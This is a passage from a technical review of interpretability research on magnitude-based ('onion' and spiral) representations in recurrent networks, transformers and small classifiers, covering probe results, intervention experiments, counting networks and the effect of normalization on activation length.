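"Old" and "new" are learned vectors for the two tokens, and *s*(*j*) is the scale for position *j*. The parameters *g*, *γ*, *β* and *b* have separate values for each channel, so *s*(*j*) is a list of scales that multiplies the difference channel by channel. With 64 channels, the edited network output the intended sequence 87% of the time, compared with 1% for swapping pairs. When *γ* and *β* were fixed at 1, which makes the scale grow by exactly one per position in every channel, accuracy fell to 21%. This control shows that the edit needs a learned dependence on position. It doesn't show that the decay must be exponential, because the control also removes the learned linear slope.

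An edit designed for a nonlinear code might succeed in any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use an arbitrary invertible map to translate between the two. They even obtained perfect intervention scores on language models with random weights, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name.

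The scale edit is far more restricted, because for a given position and pair of tokens it adds the same vector regardless of the rest of the sequence. It has 34 learned numbers per channel, 30 for the tokens and four for the scale, which makes 2,176 across 64 channels. The rotation in the failed subspace search had 2,016 degrees of freedom, so greater flexibility does not explain why the scale edit succeeded.

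### A worked example of peeling

Suppose a network must store three values, each either −1 or +1, in a single number:

*h* = *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.01*x*₃

The values +1, −1, +1 give *h* = 0.91. Decoding starts with the sign of *h*, which is positive, so *x*₁ is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so *x*₂ is −1. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so *x*₃ is +1. The same method decodes all eight combinations.

A linear probe on this state can only rank the eight possible values of *h* from low to high or high to low. This ranking separates the two values of *x*₁ perfectly. When *x*₂ is +1, *h* is 1.11, 1.09, −0.89 or −0.91, and when *x*₂ is −1, it is 0.91, 0.89, −1.09 or −1.11. Of the 16 pairs with one value from each group, the positive case is higher in 12, which gives an AUC of 0.75. For *x*₃, the positive case is higher in 10 of 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.625.

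| Variable | Scale | AUC of a linear probe | Lowest polynomial degree that separates the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| *x*₃ | 0.01 | 0.625 | 7 |

The AUC for the *k*th value is ½ + 1/2^*k*. When a random positive and a random negative example agree on all the earlier, larger values, which happens with probability 1/2^(*k*−1), the probe ranks them correctly. Otherwise the larger values determine the order, and the probe is right half the time. For a ninth value the AUC would be about 0.502.

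Unlike in the ±3/±1 example, the class means differ: *h* averages 0.1 when *x*₂ is +1 and −0.1 when it is −1, so a linear probe does slightly better than a constant guess. It still performs badly because the variation in *x*₁ is ten times as large as the difference it has to detect. A quadratic probe can't separate the two values of *x*₂ either. As *h* rises, *x*₂ goes from −1 to +1, back to −1, then to +1 again, and only a polynomial of degree three or more can change sign three times. Reading the *k*th value requires degree 2^*k* − 1, so a ninth value would require degree 511.

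Csordás and colleagues built a similar toy model that stores whole token vectors and shrinks the scale by a factor of 0.4 at each step. They chose a factor below 0.5 so that the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. With 0.4, the later tokens' scales add up to only 0.67 of the current token's (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ...). All five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

A linear probe can read the code more easily if the state has several channels that shrink at different rates. Suppose one channel holds *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and another holds *x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.1*x*₂, so a linear probe with weights −1 and +1 reads *x*₂ without error. A scale code is therefore hard for a linear probe only if the channels shrink at nearly the same rate, as they do when all the gates close simultaneously.

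### Which probes work, and in which networks

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final state. The nonlinear probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network. The peeling probe used a small neural network to identify the dominant token, subtracted that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeated the process on what remained.

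| Channels in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: swap the subspace of one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edit: swap the subspaces of token pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit: change a token at the scale of its position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Nonlinear probe (MLP) | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
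| Peeling probe | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the probe scores, a sequence appears to count as correct only if every token is right, since guessing single tokens from 30 symbols would already give 3% accuracy. A linear probe that decodes only the first token correctly would then score near zero.

The nonlinear probe's failure matters more, because researchers often use such a probe to check whether a linear one has missed something. With 64 channels it recovered 4% of the sequences, so a researcher relying on it might have concluded that the state contains hardly any information about the sequence. A new GRU, trained as a probe to output the tokens one by one without seeing its own outputs, reached only 25%. The same GRU reached 98% when it received each token it had decoded, because it could then remove that token.

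The researchers' claim that an onion representation is impossible to decode without this feedback is too strong. The peeling probe needs at most nine rounds, and a single deep feedforward network could carry out all of them. In the experiments, probes of ordinary size and training did not find this solution.

Larger networks have a linear code, and the table shows the change from one code to the other. At 256 channels, the linear probe recovers 89% of the sequences, but swapping single positions works only 18% of the time. The pair hypothesis explains this difference, because a token can be read from the pairs that contain it, but changing it requires changing both pairs. The probe result alone would have suggested that each token has its own subspace.

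The most serious difficulty in interpreting the scale edit is that it also works in the large networks. With 1,024 channels, it succeeds 94% of the time, even though swapping subspaces works perfectly in the same networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate separate subspaces because it has a separate scale for every channel. If one channel shrinks quickly and another slowly, the edit mainly changes the first for early tokens and relies more on the second for late ones. The scale edit's success alone is therefore weak evidence for a magnitude code. The case for a magnitude code in the 64-channel networks depends on three results together: the scale edit works, swapping subspaces fails, and only probes that peel can read the sequence.

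The peeling probe also works on representations that aren't onions. It recovered 96% of the sequences at 64 channels in the GRUs trained without feedback, which store pairs in subspaces. The scale edit was more selective, with 41% in those networks against 87% in the ones with feedback.

### Size, order and precision

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks learn onion representations because they have too few dimensions to give every combination of token and position its own orthogonal direction. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, but a state with 64 channels has only 64 mutually orthogonal directions. An onion representation needs to distinguish only 30 directions, because it can reuse them at every scale.

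A shortage of room can't be the full explanation, however, because the networks trained without feedback also had 64 channels, yet they solved the task perfectly and learned a code from which a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. Feedback makes peeling possible, which is useful when the state is small. At 48 channels, the networks with feedback still repeated 95% of the sequences, while those without it did poorly. The task doesn't require a scale code. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes recurrent networks that learned a similar task, repeating a stream of inputs over and over, and stored each variable along its own set of directions.

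The implications for large language models are unclear. They have far more channels than these GRUs, but they also have far more to represent. Csordás and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a large model may have little room relative to its number of features and so face the same pressure.

An onion representation also restricts how a network can use its memory. The network must remove the first four tokens to read the fifth, which is fine for repeating a list but awkward for answering a question about its fifth item. Mistakes in decoding one token also carry over to later ones. In the example with three values, decoding *x*₁ wrongly leaves an error of 2, which is 20 times the size of the second layer. The researchers accept that the code suits sequences that a network recalls in order or in reverse, but can't serve as a general memory.

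Numerical precision sets another limit. Many networks use bf16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. If each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the seventh has a scale of about 0.004, and rounding would blur or erase it in a channel whose value is near 1. Even so, Csordás and colleagues found that networks learned onion representations easily in bf16. They suspect that many channels hold redundant copies, so their rounding errors partly cancel.

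### The spiral hypothesis

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for onion representations in a network that repeats English words, which have structure that random tokens lack. They also examined recordings from human auditory cortex.

The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) model, another kind of gated recurrent network, with 128 units. It learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as strings of phonemes, the sounds that make up a word. It also repeats 97% of unfamiliar pseudowords that sound like English. The LSTM's state consists of two vectors of 128 numbers each, which the researchers joined into one vector of 256.

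They first measured how much each phoneme changes the state by subtracting the state before the phoneme from the state after it. The length of this change shrinks from one position to the next, as in an onion representation. The length stayed constant across positions in three untrained networks of the same design, so the decline comes from training.

The change for a given phoneme pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions, but in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones. If magnitude alone encoded position, the direction would be the same wherever the phoneme occurred. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed the spiral hypothesis, in which a phoneme's vector both shrinks and turns as its position advances. For example, a vector that halves in length and turns by 30 degrees at each step would go from (1, 0) to (0.43, 0.25) and then to (0.13, 0.22).

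The measured change depends on the earlier phonemes as well as the new one, so the turning could only reflect context. To test whether the network uses the turning, the researchers edited the state as Csordás and colleagues had done, replacing one phoneme with another at a chosen position. The onion edit used the original formula for the scale. The spiral edit used a scale that can only decay towards a baseline, and rotated pairs of channels by an angle proportional to the position. Neither edit used information about the surrounding phonemes.

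| Edit | Target is a pseudoword | Target is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the subspace of one position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Swap the subspaces of phoneme pairs | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The spiral edit does better than the onion edit in both cases, mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the scales are small and close together and the angle helps to tell positions apart. It also has fewer parameters for position, 896 against 1,024.

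Adding the rotation to the decaying scale raised accuracy on pseudowords from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the onion scale lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. Momeni and colleagues explain the drop by noting that the onion scale already lets the direction change. Its exponential and linear parts can have different weights in each channel, so the proportions between channels change with position. The original onion edit therefore did not test magnitude alone.

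One of the paper's additional comparisons is a stricter test using an edit called rank 1, which multiplies a fixed pattern across channels by a single number for each position. The vector for a given replacement therefore lies along the same line at every position and can vary only in size and sign. In single runs on pseudowords, this edit scored 0.635, against 0.650 for the onion edit and 0.729 for the spiral edit. The best edit, which combined eight such patterns without assuming any regular change over positions, scored 0.780. Magnitude alone thus captures much, but not all, of what the network uses. A scale that changed linearly with position scored 0.658, so these results are not specific evidence for exponential decay either.

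The spiral edit had almost no advantage over the onion edit when both the original and the target were real words, scoring 0.996 against 0.994. The decoder may correct a slightly inaccurate edit when the result is close to a familiar word, in which case the difference would appear only with unfamiliar targets. That would also fit the rise in the spiral edit's accuracy on pseudowords, from 0.722 to 0.866, when the researchers excluded those with three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words. Starting the learned phoneme vectors from the network's input vectors instead of the average state changes also raised the spiral edit's accuracy, from 0.720 to 0.807, a gain nearly as large as the gap between the spiral and onion edits. The main comparison used the same starting point for both edits.

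In this network, then, position depends on both size and angle, so magnitude alone is an incomplete account. The small GRUs may also combine the two, because the edit that worked on them could change direction as well as size. The different codes can be connected by how far a token's vector turns between positions. If it doesn't turn at all, the result is a pure onion representation, and if it turns by 90 degrees each time into a new dimension, each position has its own subspace. Momeni and colleagues suggest measuring whether the angle grows towards 90 degrees in larger networks. Their own evidence comes from one trained network and one language.

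### State-space models and transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspected that onion representations could also arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, but tested neither. Lee and colleagues list onion representations only for GRUs in their September 2026 table of evidence for and against linear representations.

State-space models have the mechanisms needed to store sequence position as scale. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes the update in Mamba, a well-known state-space model. At each step, Mamba multiplies the old state by a decay factor and adds the new input, and a gate controls both the decay and the strength of the new input. If the decay factor were always 0.4, the state after three tokens would be proportional to *x*₃ + 0.4*x*₂ + 0.16*x*₁. This is an onion representation with the most recent token at the largest scale, which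 suits recall in reverse order. Storing the first token at the largest scale would require a gate that closes as the sequence goes on. Mamba computes its gate from the current input alone, so a layer could do this only if its input already carried information about position. Different parts of the state can also decay at different rates, which would make the positions linearly readable, as in the two-channel example.

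*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines the state of trained Mamba models on a different memory task, in which the model reads pairs of keys and values and must return the value for any key. Projecting the state onto the vocabulary approximately recovered the table of pairs, although the state had looked meaningless before. An onion representation is unsuitable for this task because the model must be able to access the pairs in any order, so the result doesn't show how Mamba would store a list that it only has to repeat.

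McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment on list copying in transformers in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained feedforward networks, GRUs and transformers to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. One of the transformers had to store the whole list in a single vector. They then approximated each network's vectors by a sum over the letters in the list, where each term contains the products of the entries of a letter's vector and its position's vector. Given these approximations, the original decoders produced the correct list at least 97% of the time on average in every combination of network and task. Editing one letter in such a sum also changed the output as intended almost every time.

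These results fit a scale code and separate subspaces equally well. The sum is an onion representation if the position vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and it gives each position its own subspace if they are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). McCoy and colleagues note that a linear procedure can recover each letter exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, which multiples of a single vector are not. The lengths and angles of the fitted position vectors would therefore help distinguish the two codes, but the accuracy of the fit does not. The same applies to their results on seven large language models, where they approximated the vector at the full stop after a list of three to five nouns. They checked these approximations by training a separate transformer to write out the list from that vector. This transformer generates one word at a time, so it could in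 principle peel an onion representation as well as read separate subspaces.

Transformers can encode position by size in a simpler way. Many receive explicit position information, but some language models work without it. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studied such a model with random weights and random inputs. In its first attention layer, each token receives roughly the average of one vector for itself and one for each earlier token. Averaging more random vectors gives a shorter vector, because they partly cancel. The variance of each entry in the average at position *m* is proportional to 1/*m*, so the typical length halves between the first and the fourth position. A model such as BERT, in which every token attends to the whole text, gets no such signal because it averages the same number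 of vectors at every position.

Under these assumptions the attention output has a mean of zero at every position, so a linear probe could not learn the position from it. Chi and colleagues found that a small nonlinear probe on the whole model could estimate a token's position, and that its estimates were better when the model had more layers.

Normalization does not remove this information completely. The model adds the attention output to the token's own vector before it normalizes the sum. With the paper's settings, the variance from attention is about 236 times the variance of the token's own vector at the first position, but only about half the variance of that vector at position 512. Normalization preserves this ratio. After training on ordinary text, the variance from attention still declined with position in nearly the same way in the lowest layer, but not in higher layers. Chi and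 colleagues measured the decline but did not alter it, so their experiments don't establish whether the trained model uses length to keep track of position.

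## Small networks that classify and count

A recurrent network can use magnitude to mark a token's position, and a feedforward network can use it to store a yes-or-no feature. An example of the second use is the text classifier from BlueDot's 2026 competition, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. Entrants had to find which of eight features one layer of the classifier doesn't represent linearly, and work out how the layer does represent it.

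### The country feature

The classifier takes a short text and predicts whether it mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and which of two sentiments it expresses. MiniLM, a ready-made sentence encoder, turns the text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network with ReLU units computes eight separate probabilities from them. Each of the eight predictions is right about 95% of the time or more. The layer examined here has 64 units.

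One entrant trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe for each feature on this layer. For seven of the features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the nonlinear one 0.987.

The entrant then tested possible explanations, starting with the simplest, that country was a logical combination of two other features, such as "food or person, but not both". They combined the labels of all 21 pairs of other features using AND, OR and exclusive or (XOR, true when exactly one of the two is true). None of the 63 combinations matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time, so country is not a by-product of two other labels. This test used only labels, so it can't show how the network arranges its activations.

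The entrant next tested whether country texts cluster around a centre of their own. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean gave an accuracy of 49.5%. The entrant concluded that country texts have no common centre, but the result doesn't show this, because the nearest-mean rule is a linear probe. A vector *x* is nearer to the mean *m*₁ than to *m*₀ when ‖*x* − *m*₁‖² < ‖*x* − *m*₀‖². The term ‖*x*‖² appears on both sides and cancels, so the rule only compares a weighted sum of the components of *x* with a threshold. It fails whenever the two means coincide, even if one class lies close to the shared centre and the other far from it.

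Vector length did better. Texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors, and ranking the texts from shortest vector to longest gave an AUC of 0.79. A clean length code would have given an AUC close to 1, but a scale code can produce an intermediate value like this.

The entrant reduced the 64 activations to their first eight principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and trained a quadratic probe on those. This cut the number of parameters to fit from 2,145 to 45. The probe reached an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.86 using two components and about 0.99 using twelve.

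The probe's largest eigenvalue by magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. Its eigenvector alone gave an AUC of 0.944. Because the eigenvalue is negative, the probe predicts that a text mentions a country when the text's component along this eigenvector is close to zero. The eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction that a linear probe uses for food. The entrant therefore squared the component along the food direction and used the result alone to predict country, with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of this component indicates whether the text mentions a food, and its size indicates whether the text mentions a country.

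The two features share an axis even though they are almost uncorrelated in the data. Each of the four combinations of food and country occurred in between 365 and 386 of the 1,500 texts.

### Magnitude or exclusive or

A second entrant instead described the same layer as a "pure XOR" of country and food. They found the direction that separates country from non-country texts when food is held fixed, projected the activations onto it, and multiplied the result by +1 for food texts and −1 for the others. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe for country from 43% to 93%.

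The ±3/±1 example from the discussion of linear probes shows why this works, with texts that mention a country at −1 and +1 and the rest at −3 and +3:

| Text mentions | Component on the food axis | After multiplying by the food sign |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | +3 | 3 |
| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 3 |

Multiplying a number by its own sign gives its absolute value. If both entrants' axes are roughly the same, as the similarity of 0.87 suggests, then the food-sign correction and the squared component recover the same quantity. The entrants' claims about XOR are also compatible, because the first ruled out a relation between the labels, while the second described a relation between country and the activations.

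The term "XOR" could still mislead, because it suggests two directional codes whose product gives the answer. Another entrant found that distance from the centre of a plane carried the country label. In the plane that best predicted country, a probe reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the best single line. Direction from the centre of that plane predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. If the network had used two directional codes, such as food on one axis and "exactly one of food and country" on another, all four kinds of text would have been equally far from the centre, and the angle alone would have revealed the country label. The single dominant eigenvalue also fits a magnitude code better than an interaction.

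The layer therefore uses a scale code for country that lies mostly along the food axis but also depends partly on a second dimension. The first entrant's claim that all the information about country lies on one axis is slightly too strong.

### How the network uses the code

Interventions confirmed that the classifier relies on this distance. The entrant who found the plane moved texts towards or away from its centre, keeping their direction and the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving texts without a country inwards switched the network's "country" answer on 82.1% of the time, and moving texts with a country outwards switched it off 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed in only about 1% of cases.

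The same entrant then replaced each text's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, so the rest of the layer holds no copy of country that the network can use. Accuracy on the other features, including food, fell by at most about two percentage points, so the network must also represent food outside the plane.

The second entrant's linear probes read country with 99% accuracy in the layer before the 64-unit layer, 43% in the 64-unit layer itself and 96% in the layer after. The drop happens in the ReLU step. Before this step, 53 of the 64 units have negative values for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those units alone reads country with 98.1% accuracy. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which deletes this linear copy. The distance code allows 93.1% accuracy before the step and 94.8% after it.

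The next layer turns distance back into a direction. Each of its 16 most important units for country is zero on one side of a line in the plane and grows with distance from the line on the other. The active sides face outwards in different directions, so the sum of these units approximates distance from the centre. This is a two-dimensional version of computing |*x*| as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

### Whether ordinary training produces this code

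BlueDot introduced the puzzle by writing, "Most neural networks represent features linearly in their activations. Ours doesn't." It told entrants which layer to examine and that exactly one feature in that layer was nonlinear, but it did not publish the training method. BlueDot did not make clear whether it deliberately built the encoding into the network or selected a network that happened to have it.

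Circumstantial evidence suggests that the organisers deliberately built the network this way. Ordinary training would be unlikely to place the whole linear copy of one feature, and of no other, in units that the next step sets to zero. One entrant suspected that the organisers had penalised the network whenever a linear probe could read country at that layer, and several entrants hid features in their own networks by similar means. Another entrant trained a network of the same design on the eight labels alone, restricting only three of the 64 units. A linear probe read country from the same layer of this network with an AUC of 0.9996, so the task itself does not force a network to use a magnitude code.

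The puzzle shows that a network can store a feature by magnitude and use it in later layers while a linear probe for that feature performs at chance. Its organisers chose or made the example for a competition, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training leads to such codes.

### Networks that learn to count

Networks trained only to perform a task give better evidence on that point. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers to match quantities. Each network receives between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and must produce one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end symbol. No token or label stands for a number. Psychologists have used a similar task with people whose language lacks exact number words.

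In the first of three versions, the demonstration tokens were a random mix of three kinds. In the second, they were all alike. In the third, the network used a single token for both demonstration and response.

A network could solve the task by keeping one count that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response, and stopping when the count reaches zero. It could also keep two counts that both go up, and stop when they are equal. Both programs give the same output, so Grant and colleagues used interventions to tell them apart. They learned a rotation of the network's state and swapped part of the rotated state between two sequences, as Csordás and colleagues had done for tokens.

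Suppose the network has read two demonstration tokens, and the researchers replace its count with the count from a sequence with only one. If two more demonstration tokens follow, a network that keeps a single count should produce three response tokens instead of four. The table gives the share of such swaps that had exactly the predicted effect.

| Network and method | Variable swapped | Three kinds of token | One kind | Same token for both phases |
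|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | Single running count | 94.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| GRU, rotation | Count of demonstration tokens | 48.1% | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| LSTM, rotation | Single running count | 99.3% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| LSTM, rotation | Count of demonstration tokens | 54.2% | 40.9% | 86.0% |
| GRU, general linear map | Single running count | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GRU, general linear map | Count of demonstration tokens | 91.7% | 98.4% | 97.4% |

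With separate tokens for the two phases, both kinds of recurrent network behave as if they keep a single count, but GRUs that use one token throughout do not. In a plot of one such GRU, the state moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps back to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, and then moves in the same direction at a pace that depends on the number.

Replacing the rotation with a general linear map, which may also stretch and skew the state, makes nearly all the swaps succeed for both programs. This is because the single count equals the demonstration count minus the response count, so a linear map can convert one description into the other. High accuracy with such a map therefore shows that one can control the count, but not which program the network learned. The map was less accurate for a program that moves along a fixed interval in steps of varying size, reaching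 72.2% in a GRU trained with three kinds of token and 89.4% in one trained with a single shared token.

### A number as a position on a line

In a GRU trained with three kinds of token, the state moves stepwise along a line as the demonstration tokens arrive. It jumps sideways at the trigger, then moves back along a parallel line during the response. Swapping a single component, found with a linear map, transferred the count 94.4% of the time in the GRUs and 92.4% in the LSTMs. A linear probe can read this scale code because the component is a weighted sum of the activations and changes in one direction as the count rises. A linear probe can't read the country code in the same way because that code is two-sided.

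A larger count does not always mean a longer activation vector. A network could represent the counts 1 to 4 by (−2, 5), (−1, 5), (0, 5) and (1, 5). The first entry rises steadily, but the vector's length falls from 5.39 to 5.10 to 5, then rises to 5.10. Which end of the line represents large numbers is also arbitrary. In one LSTM with 20 units that Grant and colleagues plotted, the component that encodes the count falls as the count rises.

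Single units in the same LSTM can be misleading. The activations of two units closely followed the count, but swapping both transferred the count only 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern. Swapping one component that combined all 20 units transferred it 82.6% of the time.

### Discrete or graded counts

The task uses only whole numbers, and the networks solve it almost perfectly, so each number could have its own separate state. Grant and colleagues checked for this by looking at which swaps failed. If the states were unrelated, swaps should fail equally often for all numbers. In a 128-unit GRU, however, they failed more often when the counts were large and when the two counts were far apart. The researchers therefore call the variables graded, or "symbol-like". People also find large numbers harder to compare than small ones, but they find numbers easier to compare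 when they are far apart.

Uneven data could also explain the effect of size. A sequence of 15 tokens passes through all the smaller counts, so the networks get more training on small numbers than on large ones. The data used to fit the rotation had the same imbalance, so some of the failures may come from a poor fit at large counts rather than from how the network encodes them. Grant and colleagues mention both possibilities but didn't test them.

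The networks' ability to generalise is further evidence that they don't store counts as unrelated states. The researchers left sequences of 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and kept only networks that were right more than 99% of the time on a test that included them. These networks had passed through a count of 4 while counting to higher numbers, but had never been trained on sequences where the trigger came at 4. If a network stores the count as a position on a line, it can apply what it learned at 3 and 5 to 4. The component in the 20-unit LSTM also moves in steps that look like whole numbers, so the states the network visits are discrete but arranged by size. Setting the state halfway between two counts would test more directly whether the points in between mean anything.

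A network can encode a count as an angle. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) describes an LSTM that counts from 1 to 10 and whose state turns by about 30.6 degrees per item in one plane. The angle at the end of counting correlated with the final count at 0.974. In this directional code, the ten counts span about 275 degrees. A single weighted sum of the plane's two coordinates rises for half a turn around the circle and then falls, so it could put at most seven neighbouring counts in order. A linear probe with a separate score for each count could still identify all ten. The network's states also had some number-line structure that the rotation doesn't explain, with neighbouring large numbers closer together than neighbouring small ones, so the angle may not be its only code for number.

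### Transformers that keep no running count

Grant and colleagues found no stored count in their two-layer transformers. They took one response token and replaced its entire activation vector after the first layer with one from another sequence. In the version with three kinds of token, the output still followed the original sequence 96.4% of the time. A recurrent network would have continued from the new state, since it has no other record of the past.

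A transformer can recompute the answer at each step by looking back at all earlier tokens. Updating a running count would require a new layer for every token, because each position needs the finished count from the one before it. Grant and colleagues propose that the transformers instead give each demonstration token a value of +1 and each response token a value of −1, and stop when these cancel. In a simplified one-layer transformer without position information, they added the contribution of extra tokens to the attention step, and this shifted the stopping point as predicted every time.

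Attention computes an average, so even this signal is not a count. If all tokens receive equal weight, three demonstration tokens and one response token give (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and six demonstration tokens and two response tokens give (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The values are the same even though the first sequence needs two more responses and the second needs four. In both sequences, the average reaches zero when the numbers of response and demonstration tokens are equal, which is enough for the network to stop correctly.

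## Changing the length or direction of activations in language models

In small networks, researchers have swapped the value of a single stored variable, such as a count, and checked whether the output changes as predicted. In language models, some researchers have instead changed the length or direction of whole activation vectors and measured how much the output changes. Readers can easily misinterpret the results if they don't know how normalization layers affect vector length.

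### What normalization does to length

If an edit doubles a token's vector in the residual stream from *x* to 2*x*, the next attention or feedforward step still computes the same output *f*. This is because the step takes a normalized copy of the vector as input, and doubling doesn't change that copy. But adding *f* to the vector now gives 2*x* + *f* instead of *x* + *f*, which points in a different direction.

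The longer a vector is, the less a later addition turns it. An addition of length 5 at right angles to the vector turns a vector of length 20 by 14 degrees and one of length 10 by 27 degrees. The same holds for everything that later layers add. If an edit multiplies *x* by *α*, the running sum becomes

*αx* + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … = *α*(*x* + *f*₁/*α* + *f*₂/*α* + …)

and each normalization layer removes the factor *α* outside the brackets. Multiplying a token's vector by *α* therefore affects the output exactly as if every later addition to that token were divided by *α*. (This ignores a tiny constant that normalization layers use to avoid dividing by zero.) After the last addition, multiplying the vector has no effect at all, because one more normalization layer comes before the output.

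A network can still use a variable stored as length, but only after a layer has converted the length into a direction. Suppose brightness is the length *r* of a vector (*r*, 0), and the next layer always adds (0, 5). A dim lamp with *r* = 5 becomes (5, 5), at 45 degrees to the first axis, and a bright lamp with *r* = 20 becomes (20, 5), at about 14 degrees. Normalization preserves these angles, so the following layer can read brightness from the vector's direction.

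In some models, the length of activation vectors differs greatly between tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer and ends up nearly ten times as long as the others. Adding a vector of length 100 at right angles to it would turn it by 11 degrees before this growth and by 1.6 degrees afterwards.

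The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, dividing every vector by the same constant instead of by its own standard deviation. The models predicted text almost as well as before, and the length of the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500. The first token of a text usually receives a large share of attention. It received at least 30% of the attention in 55% of heads in the original model and in 45% of heads without LayerNorm, so most of this effect does not require an unusually long vector.

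### Edits of equal size in Pythia

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared the effects of changing a vector's length and changing its direction. The main model was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A 10% stretch and a 10-degree turn are not obviously comparable, so Vardhan and Teja made both kinds of edit move the vector *h* by the same distance *δ*.

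The length edit multiplied *h* by 1 + *δ*/‖*h*‖ or 1 − *δ*/‖*h*‖, chosen at random. The direction edit rotated *h* towards a random perpendicular direction by an angle *θ*, where cos *θ* = 1 − *δ*²/(2‖*h*‖²). The researchers edited every token in each of layers 8 to 15, where vectors typically had lengths of 15 to 25. For a vector of length 20, a displacement of *δ* = 5 changes the length to 25 or 15, or rotates the vector by 14.4 degrees.

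The effect was measured on two tasks. One was predicting the next token in 281 Wikipedia sentences, scored by cross-entropy loss. The other was subject-verb agreement, tested on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and the unedited model did so for 89.5% of pairs.

| Displacement | Loss increase: length edit | Loss increase: direction edit | Agreement accuracy lost: length edit | Agreement accuracy lost: direction edit |
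|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

At the smallest displacement, changing direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing length. Changing length, however, reduced agreement accuracy more. At a displacement of 5, changing direction reduced the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 43 but lowered agreement accuracy by only 1.6 points. Changing length halved that probability and lowered agreement accuracy by 20.4 points.

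Vardhan and Teja concluded that direction and length have partly separate roles, with direction mainly determining which tokens attend to which and length affecting grammatical processing through LayerNorm. They supported this with two repair experiments. In each, they stored some intermediate results from an unedited run of the model, then restored them during an edited run.

| Restored from the unedited run | Loss recovered after direction edits | Loss recovered after length edits |
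|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They also trained probes to identify a word's part of speech. A probe on the full vector was right 82.3% of the time, one on the direction alone 81.6%, and one on the length alone 29.7%, where chance is 16.7%. To explain why length should matter for grammar, they pointed to a correlation of 0.142 between a vector's length and its word's distance from the root of the sentence's parse tree.

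### Does length carry grammatical information?

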